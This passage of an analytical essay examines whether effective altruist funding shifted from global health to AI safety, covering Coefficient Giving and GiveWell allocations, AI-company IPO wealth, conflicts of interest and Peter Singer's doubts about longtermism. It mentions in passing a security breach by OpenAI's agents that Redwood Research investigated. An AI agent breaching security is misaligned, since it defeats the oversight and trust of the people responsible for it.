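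GiveWell uses a year that runs from February to January, so that donations in late December and early January count together. This suits its own reports but makes its totals harder to add to other organizations'. It also counts a multi-year grant entirely in the year it commits the money. Two organizations can also report different amounts for the same funding. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) reports $87 million for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024, while GiveWell recorded $100 million from Open Philanthropy as money raised that year, because GiveWell was spreading a $300 million promise evenly over three years.

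The difference between money raised and money granted is larger. Moore credits GiveWell with about $490 million in 2025, excluding anything from Coefficient Giving, which closely matches what GiveWell raised from other donors for its grants and operations. But GiveWell directed only $427 million to programmes that year, including $128 million from Coefficient Giving, so other donors' money accounted for about $300 million. Counting grants instead of donations lowers the sector's total to about $1.8 billion and global health's share to 45%, and raises the share for catastrophic risks to 33%. GiveWell plans to enter each year with enough money to cover that year's grants, so most of the difference will presumably reach health programmes in 2026.

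### Whose money counts

All these shares also depend on who counts as an effective altruist funder. 80,000 Hours called the boundary very vague and left out donors who do not explicitly give under the movement's name, including the Gates Foundation. Otherwise, it might have had to add billions of dollars for cost-effective health programmes, pandemic prevention and climate work. Moore and Hoeijmakers would like to include the Gates Foundation's most effective grants, but don't yet know enough to say which those are.

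A commenter on Jacco's post thought it quite likely that most of the money for charities effective altruists admire comes from funders these counts leave out. Economists were testing aid programmes before the movement existed, and many donors have acted on the results without joining it. If such donors gave $2 billion a year to similar health programmes, including them would halve the share for catastrophic risks, from 30% to 15%, with no change in the amount given to AI safety.

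Some funders on the AI side are missing too. Moore had no 2025 figures from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which probably moves more than $10 million a year, or from Macroscopic Ventures, which had planned to give $30 million to $40 million. Even if all of that money went to AI, including it would raise the share for catastrophic risks by only about two percentage points.

Moore also counts only money that goes where an evaluator recommends, which excludes $120 million of the roughly $300 million that Founders Pledge moved in 2025. This is defensible for measuring what effective altruists achieve, but a measure of what people in the movement do with their money should probably include the excluded money.

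The wider count is a fairer measure of whether the movement has turned from aid to AI, since GiveWell's donors give in the way early effective altruists recommended. But many of them have probably never called themselves effective altruists, and 80,000 Hours said that GiveWell brings in many funders who won't support other causes. Coefficient Giving's grants are better evidence of what the leaders of the movement's main institutions think is most important.

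### Does the movement fund its own members?

Davis's larger complaint is about who receives the money. He argues that effective altruism, judged by its spending, has become a "playground and safety net" for a small and privileged group around the technology industry. He thinks AI safety suits this purpose because it supports many conferences, think tanks and fellowships whose staff are already in the movement. The article also mentions that Manifund, an effective altruist fundraising body, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud.

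The grant records offer some support for Davis's account. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $26 million in general support for the Centre for Effective Altruism in March 2022. By mid-2023, recorded donations for building the movement totaled about $290 million, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours estimated that movement building and research on how to choose causes together took 6% of the movement's money in 2019. Moore and Hoeijmakers estimate that meta charities took 10%, or about $120 million, in 2024. The categories are not identical, but the trend is in the direction Davis describes. Moore adds that Coefficient Giving has raised its budget for careers and effective giving from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026.

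Some of this money ends up outside the movement. A meta charity may spend $1 million on fundraising and bring in several million for malaria nets, and Open Philanthropy told fundraising groups that it wanted them to raise at least two dollars for each dollar it gave. Money for a conference or a student group is a better example of what Davis has in mind.

The records also list many recipients that are not effective altruist organisations. Open Philanthropy granted $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and their effects, and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. In May 2025 Good Ventures supported work on AI safety and computational complexity at the University of Texas at Austin, and gave $1.7 million to a Turkish charity that protects farm animals. But a few examples prove little either way. The grants to MIT and the biodefense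 commission total less than a third of the one to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and other grants on the list might reverse that comparison.

The recipient's name can also mislead. A university laboratory may employ people who came to AI safety through effective altruism, and an organisation that effective altruists founded may hire people who have never heard of Singer. The databases give the recipient, the purpose and the amount, but not whether the people doing the work belong to the movement. Testing Davis's claim properly would mean finding that out for a large sample of grants and comparing different years.

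Even a clear result would need some interpretation, because effective altruists took AI risk seriously before most other people did and many of them trained to work on it. A funder looking for experienced researchers will naturally find them, and paying them isn't in itself favoritism, just as it isn't when a medical charity pays doctors. It becomes a problem if insiders win grants over outsiders with better proposals, or if nobody outside the group checks whether the work is good.

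Coefficient Giving gave MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, its first $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of a few people linked to a Stanford student group. MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff. Berger's wife, who had spent a decade as a data scientist at Uber, joined them in December 2025, which Berger disclosed in a footnote to his letter. MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so being in the right social circle is hardly enough to get a place, and companies and government institutes have hired many of its graduates with their own money.

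But Coefficient Giving also funds many of the alumni jobs that Berger cites as a sign of the programme's success, and it has since committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which also brings people into the field. When the same funder pays to train researchers and then to employ them, the number who stay is weak evidence that their research is useful. Jobs at organisations that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund would be better evidence, and so would assessments of the research by people who don't depend on its grants.

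Davis's charge is less convincing when he extends it to the movement as a whole. Even if every dollar for catastrophic risks in 2025 had gone to committed effective altruists, about half of the sector's money would still have gone to global health. GiveWell alone funded programmes in 32 countries that year, including ones that provided mosquito nets, vaccinations and treatment for malnourished children.

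## Has funding for AI safety come at the expense of aid?

Some money that would otherwise have gone to global health probably went to AI safety between 2023 and 2025, but the published evidence is too limited to say how much. In October 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, partly because it saw growing opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. In 2026 it reversed course and promised $4.5 billion over three years, partly because it expects the AI boom to bring philanthropists a great deal of new money.

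Global health's share of funding from Coefficient Giving and its main funder fell by more than half between 2015 and 2025, although the amount grew many times over. Aid might have received even more if the funder had never taken up AI. Whether AI grants displaced aid depends on how the funder divides its budget.

### Dividing money among moral outlooks

Karnofsky explained the basic policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview, as he uses the term, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He estimated that campaigns against caged hens improved a hen's life for about a cent a year, while malaria nets saved a year of human life for about $100. On those figures, someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets, while someone who thinks hens don't matter should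 conclude that they do none. Karnofsky found several worldviews plausible and decided to put substantial money behind each.

Karnofsky's main argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI safety, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes, and $10 million does one unit of good in nine of them and five units in the best. Spreading $100 million evenly does 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best cause does 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would defeat the argument, but he thought the plausible outlooks were roughly comparable.

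He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. The rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and everyone else would gain far more.

By early 2018 Coefficient Giving expected to devote at least half of its capital to the long-term future. It set aside a tenth for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations, and it used that share to calculate a sum of $64 million for 2018.

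The policy limited funding for aid because money reserved for the long-term future could not be spent on bed nets. But it also protected aid, since a funder who gave future generations full weight and simply maximised expected value, as Beckstead did in his dissertation, would probably have given GiveWell nothing.

### Equalising the last dollar

Within global health, Coefficient Giving compares programmes directly. It sets a bar, the least good a dollar must do to be worth granting. A bar of 1,000 means each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save years of healthy life at $100 each. At a bar of 2,000, a healthy year may cost no more than $50.

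The aim is for the last dollar spent in each place to do equal good. Suppose GiveWell's next grant would buy healthy years at $50 each, while Coefficient Giving's weakest health grant buys them at $100. Moving $1 million from that grant to GiveWell would then buy 20,000 healthy years instead of 10,000. As GiveWell receives more, it uses up its best opportunities and has to fund weaker ones, until moving more money no longer helps.

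Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) shows how rough the comparison is in practice. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell had each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell did, partly because GiveWell is more sceptical about research and policy work. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight. Together with a smaller correction, this made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, although the programmes themselves had not changed.

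No such calculation compares malaria nets with AI safety. The bar for global health grants depends on the global health budget, which depends on an earlier decision about how much to reserve for catastrophic risks. If AI displaced aid at Coefficient Giving, it did so through that decision, which is a judgement about values and forecasts that outsiders cannot check.

### The cuts after 2021

The commitments to GiveWell's recommendations have moved up and down far more than a fixed tenth would suggest:

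| Year | Commitment | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $64m | |
| 2020 | $100m | |
| 2021 | $300m | |
| 2022 | $350m | $500m |
| 2023 to 2025 | $100m a year | $500m for 2023 |
| 2026 | $1bn | $175m |
| 2027 and 2028 | $3.5bn in total | |

In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced the tentative plan to give $500 million a year. The donors' assets had grown, and GiveWell was finding many more good programmes and hoped to direct $1 billion a year by 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, a fall in the stock market then reduced the available assets and led the organisation to allocate $350 million in 2022 instead of $500 million. That was still $50 million more than the year before, and AI was not among the reasons for the shortfall.

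The 2023 cut is harder to explain by the market alone. Open Philanthropy reported that its assets were down about a third since the end of 2021. A proportionate cut to the $500 million plan would have left about $330 million, but GiveWell's programmes got $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar from between 1,100 and 1,200 to slightly over 2,000, and it gave three causes:

- the fall in assets;
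- a review of how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks, which left global health with less than its staff had expected;
- new programmes within its health and wellbeing work, including South Asian air quality, aid policy and medical research, which had turned up better uses for the money.

The review is the best direct evidence that spending on catastrophic risks displaced aid. Open Philanthropy said it undertook the review because of the fall in assets, growing opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks and "events in the world". It did not say how much money it moved as a result or how much of that was for AI. Some of the money GiveWell lost to the new programmes still went to help poor people.

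GiveWell was also unusually exposed to any rise in the funding bar. Many of its grants are for nets, drugs and vaccines, which can absorb a lot of money with nearly constant returns, and its other donors already pay for the best ones. Open Philanthropy's money therefore supported programmes close to the bar, so raising it ruled out many of them at once. About three-quarters of the spending Open Philanthropy planned for its other health and wellbeing programmes in 2024 was already promised to the staff who ran those programmes.

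Commitments to GiveWell's programmes for 2022 and 2023 were $550 million lower than in the 2021 plan. At about $5,000 per life, that money would have saved 110,000 lives, though the real loss was probably smaller because extra money goes to less cost-effective programmes and GiveWell was already carrying some funds forward. The cut also limited what GiveWell could support. When it expected to raise $1 billion in 2025, GiveWell planned to fund programmes at least six times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. After Open Philanthropy changed its plans, GiveWell raised that minimum to ten times.

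Recorded grants for longtermist causes also fell between 2022 and 2024, so the money did not go straight to AI safety. Open Philanthropy seems mostly to have been saving its capital. Grants for catastrophic risks jumped only in 2025, to about $500 million, while funding for GiveWell's programmes stayed at the $100 million a year set two years earlier. If AI safety received money that would otherwise have gone to aid, this most likely happened in 2025. But Good Ventures' assets grew by about half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, so it could have afforded to give more to both.

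### The reversal of 2026

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026. On 23 July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a "one-off surge". Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000, mainly because it now expected much more money in later years from Good Ventures and other donors. If that money arrives, the cheapest ways to save lives will soon be funded, so it makes sense to fund more of them now and help charities grow in time to use the later money.

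Forecasts about AI, which had helped draw effective altruists away from aid, were now also a secondary reason to speed it up. If people handle transformative AI safely, the whole world might become so much richer that aid is needed less. A donor with a fixed sum for global health should then spend it sooner.

In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, published four months later on 30 November, Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion, and the surge no longer looked like a one-off. Of this, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015, and most of them were African children under five. Much of the malaria work will begin through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. Reid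 attributes the faster spending primarily to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's long-standing wish to give their money away more quickly.

The equalising rule may also have contributed. By Coefficient Giving's July conversion, its new bar of 1,000 corresponded to 4.5 times the value of cash in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar was still 6 times, so its weakest grants did about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's, and the rule favoured sending GiveWell more money.

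Most of the money has not yet reached a charity. By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had made 30 grants on GiveWell's advice in 2026, worth about $373.4 million, or 37% of the year's commitment. They include $62.6 million for more than 16 million nets in Nigeria, and $13.7 million to vaccinate children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo through VillageReach, the charity that Dario Amodei chose for his 2009 donation. Grants normally lag behind promises because GiveWell has to investigate programmes before recommending them. The previous December, Coefficient Giving had doubted that GiveWell could spend even $175 million within the year.

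The remaining billions are less certain than the grants. GiveWell's programmes received $100 million in 2023 after a tentative plan for $500 million, and Coefficient Giving warned in July that much of the future funding behind its decision depended on "some extremely volatile assets". The November announcement uses the firmer word "commitments", but a fall in share prices could still reduce the funding.

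Some effective altruists now have the opposite complaint. *Eric Dalva's quick takes* argues that the July decision was a mistake, because over ten years money would do more good in areas such as AI, biosecurity and the defence of American democracy. The same discussion cites Moskovitz as saying that he and his colleagues were "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". If every budget is growing, the extra money for GiveWell need not have been cut from AI safety, although it could have been spent there instead.

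### Money from the AI boom

Most of the new donors that Coefficient Giving expects own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company has separately pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, to a public benefit fund. Open Philanthropy once calculated that a funder like itself does the most good by spending 8% to 10% of its remaining assets each year. At that rate, the fund alone would give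 away $6 billion to $7.5 billion in its first year, at least three times what the whole effective altruist sector moved in 2025.

It is unclear how much of this will go to aid. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's fund can give to charities or pay people directly, but will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. The company has mentioned responding to AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. It plans to keep much of its AI safety research in-house, so the fund may go mostly to other things. Many staff also have money to give. Anthropic matched donations by early employees three to one, and about half of its workforce takes part in some form of donation matching.

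The evidence about where the founders will give their own money is indirect. Semafor calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, alongside OpenAI's foundation. Donors who gave through it could support bed nets, AI safety or both. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students, and Amodei gave to global health for years, but that doesn't mean they will fund it now.

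A smaller amount of AI wealth is already committed to aid. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced on 26 October that the charity would receive any shares Coefficient Giving obtains from these investments. Their value is uncertain, and the charity warned its supporters that the gift would produce no cash for some time. If one of the AI safety companies succeeds, money that Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety will help pay for malaria nets.

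### Can the movement still criticise AI companies?

Taking this money may compromise people who warn about AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), published the day Anthropic listed, Connor Williams argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with the industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

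Émile Torres (2026) had made a harsher case in September, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres, who regards the movement as a dangerous cult, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and thinks we should worry about the billions its listing will bring to effective altruism. Much of the evidence comes from FTX. Torres accuses the movement's leaders of repeating the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse.

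Torres's description of Anthropic goes too far, since many of the company's owners and employees have no connection to effective altruism. But the FTX case is relevant, because people who depended on one donor's money had a reason not to look closely at him.

The worry applies even if everyone is honest. Suppose a new law would make AI safer but cut Anthropic's value by a fifth. The public benefit fund would lose $15 billion, and the founders' gifts would shrink in proportion. A policy group that hoped for some of that money would have a reason to oppose the law, or just to study something else. Staff who also believed the money would save children from malaria might find the temptation harder to resist, because giving in would seem altruistic to them.

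According to the Against Malaria Foundation, Coefficient Giving is giving the shares away to keep its work on AI policy credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds. A malaria charity is a sensible recipient because it has no AI policy work for the shares to influence.

The arrangement deals well with the conflict of interest over shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments, but it leaves a larger one. It does not cover shares that future donors own, and Coefficient Giving has increased its spending because it expects those donors to be generous. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports. Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents,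 runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of funding depends on AI companies going public.

Redwood had this funding and still investigated OpenAI, a leading AI company, which also counts against the strongest form of the objection. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a stricter test would be whether groups that hope for money from Anthropic's founders are as willing to investigate Anthropic.

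The founders could reduce the problem by giving their shares early to independent foundations that sell them and invest the proceeds elsewhere. A grantee's income would then no longer rise and fall with the price of AI stocks. As long as the founders have only pledged the money, grantees have a reason to please the donors and protect the share price.

### What would show that AI displaced aid?

Open Philanthropy's budgets from before and after the 2023 review would be the most direct evidence, but it has published only the direction of the change. For example, if its assets fell by a third, its planned spending on global health fell by half and its planned spending on catastrophic risks stayed the same, then global health lost more than the fall in assets can explain. The difference would be a fair estimate of the displacement.

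GiveWell's other donors offer a rough comparison. In April 2023 GiveWell's median forecast for 2024 was $421 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, but it raised $307 million from them, 27% less. Open Philanthropy's commitment for 2023 was 80% below its earlier plan. So a weak market for donations probably explains part of the cut, and something particular to Open Philanthropy explains a good deal more. That could be AI, the new health programmes or GiveWell's unusual sensitivity to the bar, and this comparison can't distinguish between them.

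To tell whether smaller donors have moved money from aid to AI safety, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. About 24% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2019 had moved away from global poverty as their top cause, but the survey does not show whether their donations moved too. A programmer's donation to AI research displaces aid if it replaces donations for bed nets, but not if the programmer would otherwise have given nothing.

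It also matters whether aid programs lost the money or will only receive it later. Good Ventures intends to spend nearly everything it has within its founders' lifetimes, and much of the money it held back in 2023 may therefore pay for bed nets in 2027. Those nets would save other children, but they would come too late for the children who died during the delay.

The next fall in AI share prices could provide better evidence than the last one of whether Coefficient Giving puts AI safety ahead of global health, if it publishes its budgets for both. A large cut to GiveWell alone would be weak evidence, because its grants are the easiest to expand and contract. If the whole global health budget shrank by a much larger proportion than the AI safety budget, that would be strong evidence that AI had come first.

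## What are Singer's reservations about longtermism?

Singer agrees with longtermists that suffering a thousand years from now matters just as much as suffering today, and he thinks human extinction would be a tragedy. His reservations are mostly practical. Since 2019 he has argued that we often don't know how to make extinction less likely, and that people who treat it as the overriding concern may neglect or even harm people alive today. He also thinks the subject appeals to too few people to be the public face of effective altruism. But in October 2026, when the Trump administration was attacking the movement for its warnings about AI, he defended those warnings.

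### A cause for a narrower audience

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2019, Singer told Wiblin and colleagues that he accepted the case for longtermism but was less happy with the effective altruism movement's strategy. Some members wanted to concentrate on a few rich and sophisticated donors. Singer considered this a mistake, because people who give modest amounts account for much of the money that charities receive, and he hoped the movement could change how all of them give. He thought global poverty, perhaps together with animal welfare, was the best cause for attracting them. He respected those who worked on existential risk and wanted them to continue, but he was "troubled" that their work was becoming the movement's public face.

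Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, replied that fighting poverty and working on the long-term future need different kinds of movement. Almost anyone can usefully donate to fight poverty, while work on the long-term future depends more on a small number of people in research and policy. He wondered whether longtermists should use a separate name. Singer called that a possibility but thought that longtermists would also benefit from a broad movement. He recalled that when he began writing about animals, most people in the animal movement cared about cats and dogs. Some of them later took up the cause of farm animals, and people who join effective altruism to help the poor might likewise stay and hear the arguments about the future. In the movement's 2019 survey, members reported shifts away from global poverty and toward catastrophic risks, which fits the analogy.

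Singer also doubted that people knew how to reduce some of the risks. NASA can track asteroids, and engineers could develop a way to deflect one. He thought people also had a good idea of how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and perhaps from pandemics. He was happy for significant resources to go to such work, though he would not name a percentage. But he found it hard to be confident that anything people did now would reduce the risk from AI. Some researchers had told him that artificial general intelligence was far off. If it was 50 years away, he reasoned, people would understand the problem much better in 20 or 30.

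Wiblin answered that forecasts ranged from ten years to a hundred, so at least a few people should start now as insurance. Singer agreed, provided that the investment stayed modest. Wiblin was right, because waiting 20 years makes sense if AI will certainly take 50, but not if there is an even chance that it will arrive in ten, before the work has begun.

### Do people respond to extinction?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, four in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 participants. No participant had to donate money or join anything, so the studies test Singer's claim about public appeal only indirectly.

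Most of the people surveyed did care about extinction. About two-thirds of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese said it would be bad if humanity died out within a century. In the first American study, 92% of the 185 participants thought humanity could reduce the risk. The median respondent guessed that 2% of the world's income goes toward reducing it and thought that 11% should. Asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority of governments and society.

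People gave extinction much less priority when they had to rank it against other issues. In another study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. On average, they put healthcare first and poverty second. Extinction came sixth, behind education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

People ranked preventing extinction low even though they saw a real risk of it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% for preventing it to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. But these answers do not seem to reflect settled views. In the first American study, 71% of respondents set the required chance higher than their own estimate of the risk. At least a third must therefore have set it higher while also agreeing that preventing extinction should already be the top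 priority.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one of them, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how people wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing current problems such as healthcare and homelessness.

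The other experiment, with 568 people, tested the argument that effective altruists use. Half of them spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and most of this half got at least two of three exercises right. The trained group gave extinction no more priority than the untrained group did, and thought it less likely, with a median estimate of 5% against 12%.

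This supports Singer, since it suggests that explaining expected value will not win over the general public. But many respondents probably took "poverty" to mean poverty in America, and none of the studies included questions about malaria or caged hens. The averages also don't show how divided people were. Their rankings of extinction varied more than if everyone had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom. A movement with a few thousand active members can grow a good deal by appealing only to the first group.

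The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether it was more important to fund work to prevent extinction or other areas of government, such as education and health care. On average, respondents favoured preventing extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' two experiments, the groups given no special preparation leaned in opposite directions, even though both experiments used the same scale.

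### The hinge of history

Singer's best-known criticism concerns people who already accept longtermism. It appears in *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021), a Project Syndicate column responding to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that we may be living at the start of the brief period in which the galaxy goes from almost lifeless to largely populated. By 2100, he suggested, people might be able to build self-sufficient settlements on other planets. Their descendants, who might be digital minds, could spread across the galaxy and last for tens of billions of years. We have seen no sign of other intelligent life, so if we die out, perhaps nobody else will do this. Derek Parfit had written similarly in 2011 that we live "during the hinge of history".

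Singer granted that this could be true. But he warned, citing the philosopher Émile Torres, that this view can make every problem except extinction seem almost insignificant, and can provide a reason to do almost anything that helps us survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich" to justify theirs. Singer did not suggest that any longtermist would condone atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name.

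He therefore recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now or in the near future. He wrote that if we are at the hinge of history, reducing poverty and widening access to schooling are "as likely to move things in the right direction" as nearly any alternative, and that if we are not, they will have been good things to do anyway. Singer thus came close to saying that aid is the best protection against extinction, a possibility that he, Beckstead and Wage had left open in 2013.

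He gave no evidence for this answer. When a member reposted the column on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as work aimed directly at it, such as AI safety research. That is surely right for some dangers. Better schools might help a country make wiser decisions about AI, but they would not stop an asteroid, and in 2019 Singer himself had wanted engineers to develop technology to deflect asteroids. Beckstead had also noted that faster economic development could make extinction more likely.

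Aid does good even if it has no effect on extinction, but this advantage matters less the more future people one counts. Suppose that spending $41 million on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by two in a million. The same money would save about 8,200 people through GiveWell. If only people alive today count, aid would also have to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million to do as much good as AI safety. If 100 billion future people count too, aid would have to lower it by about 1.9 in a million, almost as much as the work designed to do so. Singer's answer is therefore much easier to believe for someone who gives future people little weight.

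Singer's more general advice, to choose measures that also help people alive now, is easier to defend. Vaccine research, arms control and safer AI all do this. The advice mainly counts against projects such as underground refuges, which would help hardly anyone alive today.

### Would the warning apply to Singer's own causes?

Readers on the forum also objected to the comparison with communism and Nazism. One argued that a view can be true even if it is dangerous to publicise, and that people should then present it carefully rather than reject it. The same reader thought Singer's comparison could itself do harm, because if future people matter, making longtermism disreputable may hurt a great many of them. It also seemed unfair to this reader to group longtermism only with utopian ideologies that people had abused, when it also resembles views that extended moral concern to groups previously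 left out.

Another reader thought the argument proved too much. Someone could have told the young Singer that anyone who took the suffering of billions of farm animals seriously might use it to justify genocide. He probably would not have been persuaded, and he went on to write *Animal Liberation*.

This reply is especially awkward for Singer because of his own ethics. In 2019 he told Wiblin and colleagues that he would torture a terrorist's innocent five-year-old daughter if this would reveal where a nuclear bomb was and save millions. He cannot object to longtermism just because it might require something terrible when enough is at stake, since he believes morality sometimes requires that. Another commenter pointed out that philosophers who think certain acts are always wrong can rule out atrocities on principle.

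Singer can still object to overconfidence. His example assumes good evidence that the torture will work. Nobody has comparable evidence about how an action will affect the next billion years, but the stakes are so large that multiplying them by a guess can justify almost anything. If this is what he is warning about, the warning is a good one and applies even if longtermists are right about the value of the future.

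Singer said something similar in May 2023, in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*. The economist Tyler Cowen described a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, to about 1.2 after ten rounds, but by then there is a 99.9% chance that none is left. Cowen had once asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing, and Bankman-Fried said yes.

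Singer found the problem "somewhat baffling" and did not claim to have solved it. He thought Bankman-Fried had been too confident in his own ability to get things right, and had allegedly ignored basic rules such as not stealing clients' money. Singer said that people who can't be sure what will turn out best should sometimes follow rules of thumb. Such rules are a better safeguard against the abuses he described in 2021 than refusing to think about the distant future, because they also guard against someone who would commit fraud to help the poor.

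### Callousness and interesting problems

Cowen also asked what effective altruists should do differently. Singer was concerned about how far they had moved toward thinking about the next million or even billion years. He again doubted that people could be sure of making a positive difference. He also worried that encouraging people to ignore present suffering might make them more callous, which could make the world worse in the long run. He wanted effective altruists to focus more, though not exclusively, on extreme poverty, animal suffering and climate change.

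The harm Singer describes would affect the long-term future, so longtermists have their own reasons to take his concern seriously. The conference attendees who called global poverty a "rounding error" in 2015 showed the attitude he feared. But he offered no evidence that longtermism makes people callous in general, and many people who now work on or fund AI safety also give to charities for the poor.

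When Cowen asked whether the movement put too much emphasis on the risk from artificial general intelligence, Singer said yes, though he admitted he was no expert. He suspected that people in AI like this kind of problem, since working out how to align a superintelligent machine with human values is in some ways more interesting than how to help hens in factory farms. That may be true, but an interesting problem can also be urgent, so its appeal doesn't show that AI risk was getting too much attention.

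Singer's doubts about longtermism did not come from thinking human extinction would be a small loss. Cowen asked whether extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were many intelligent aliens too far away ever to reach us. Singer said the loss of happiness would be just the same. He also said he would side with aliens who replaced us if they gave full weight to human interests and the result really was a better world. A longtermist who counts future happiness the same way could give both answers.

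### An open question

Asked about longtermism in *Peter Singer*, a *New York Times* interview (Marchese, 2024), Singer said that if he could be certain of reducing more suffering in a thousand years than he could today, it would be right to do so. But we lack that certainty, which he called a "big barrier" to putting the future first. He presumably meant that we have much better evidence about the effects of bed nets than about our effects on the far future. Requiring certainty would set the standard too high, because nobody who buys a net is certain that it will save a child.

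Singer was less sure than before about the value of the future. He called it "still an open question" whether it is as bad for happy people never to exist as it is for an existing person to lose the chance of a happy life. He saw extinction as a tragic loss but could not say how it compared with tragedies that might happen to a billion people now. He thought it could be reasonable to focus on the present, where we can be more confident about what we are doing.

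David Marchese suggested that longtermism conflicts with common sense. In his example, someone who sees a fire in the yard should put it out and save the people in danger, not keep working on a fire retardant that might save millions one day. Singer distrusted this intuition because our ancestors evolved to deal with immediate problems and could do nothing about the distant future. He agreed that the person should put out the fire, but because they can be confident of doing a lot of good and can go back to the retardant tomorrow. Donors have a harder choice, because extreme poverty will still be there tomorrow and they cannot spend the same dollar on both bed nets and AI research.

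Podcasts from 2025 and 2026 add little to these objections. The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* is an interview with Singer in a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. On *Lives Well Lived*, which he hosts with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer asked William MacAskill how he balances present problems with concern for future generations. MacAskill said that we should work on present problems, but that extinction would be extremely bad because there would be no future. Singer does not object in the published extracts, but he was hosting, so this is not good evidence that he agrees.

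MacAskill added that the AI risk he now worried about most was an intense concentration of power. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, thinks many longtermists have moved in this direction. Possible reasons include more promising work on alignment, faster progress in AI and concern about how the United States is governed. A small group that seized power using AI would harm people alive today as well as their descendants, so work to prevent this fits Singer's 2021 advice.

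### The attacks of 2026

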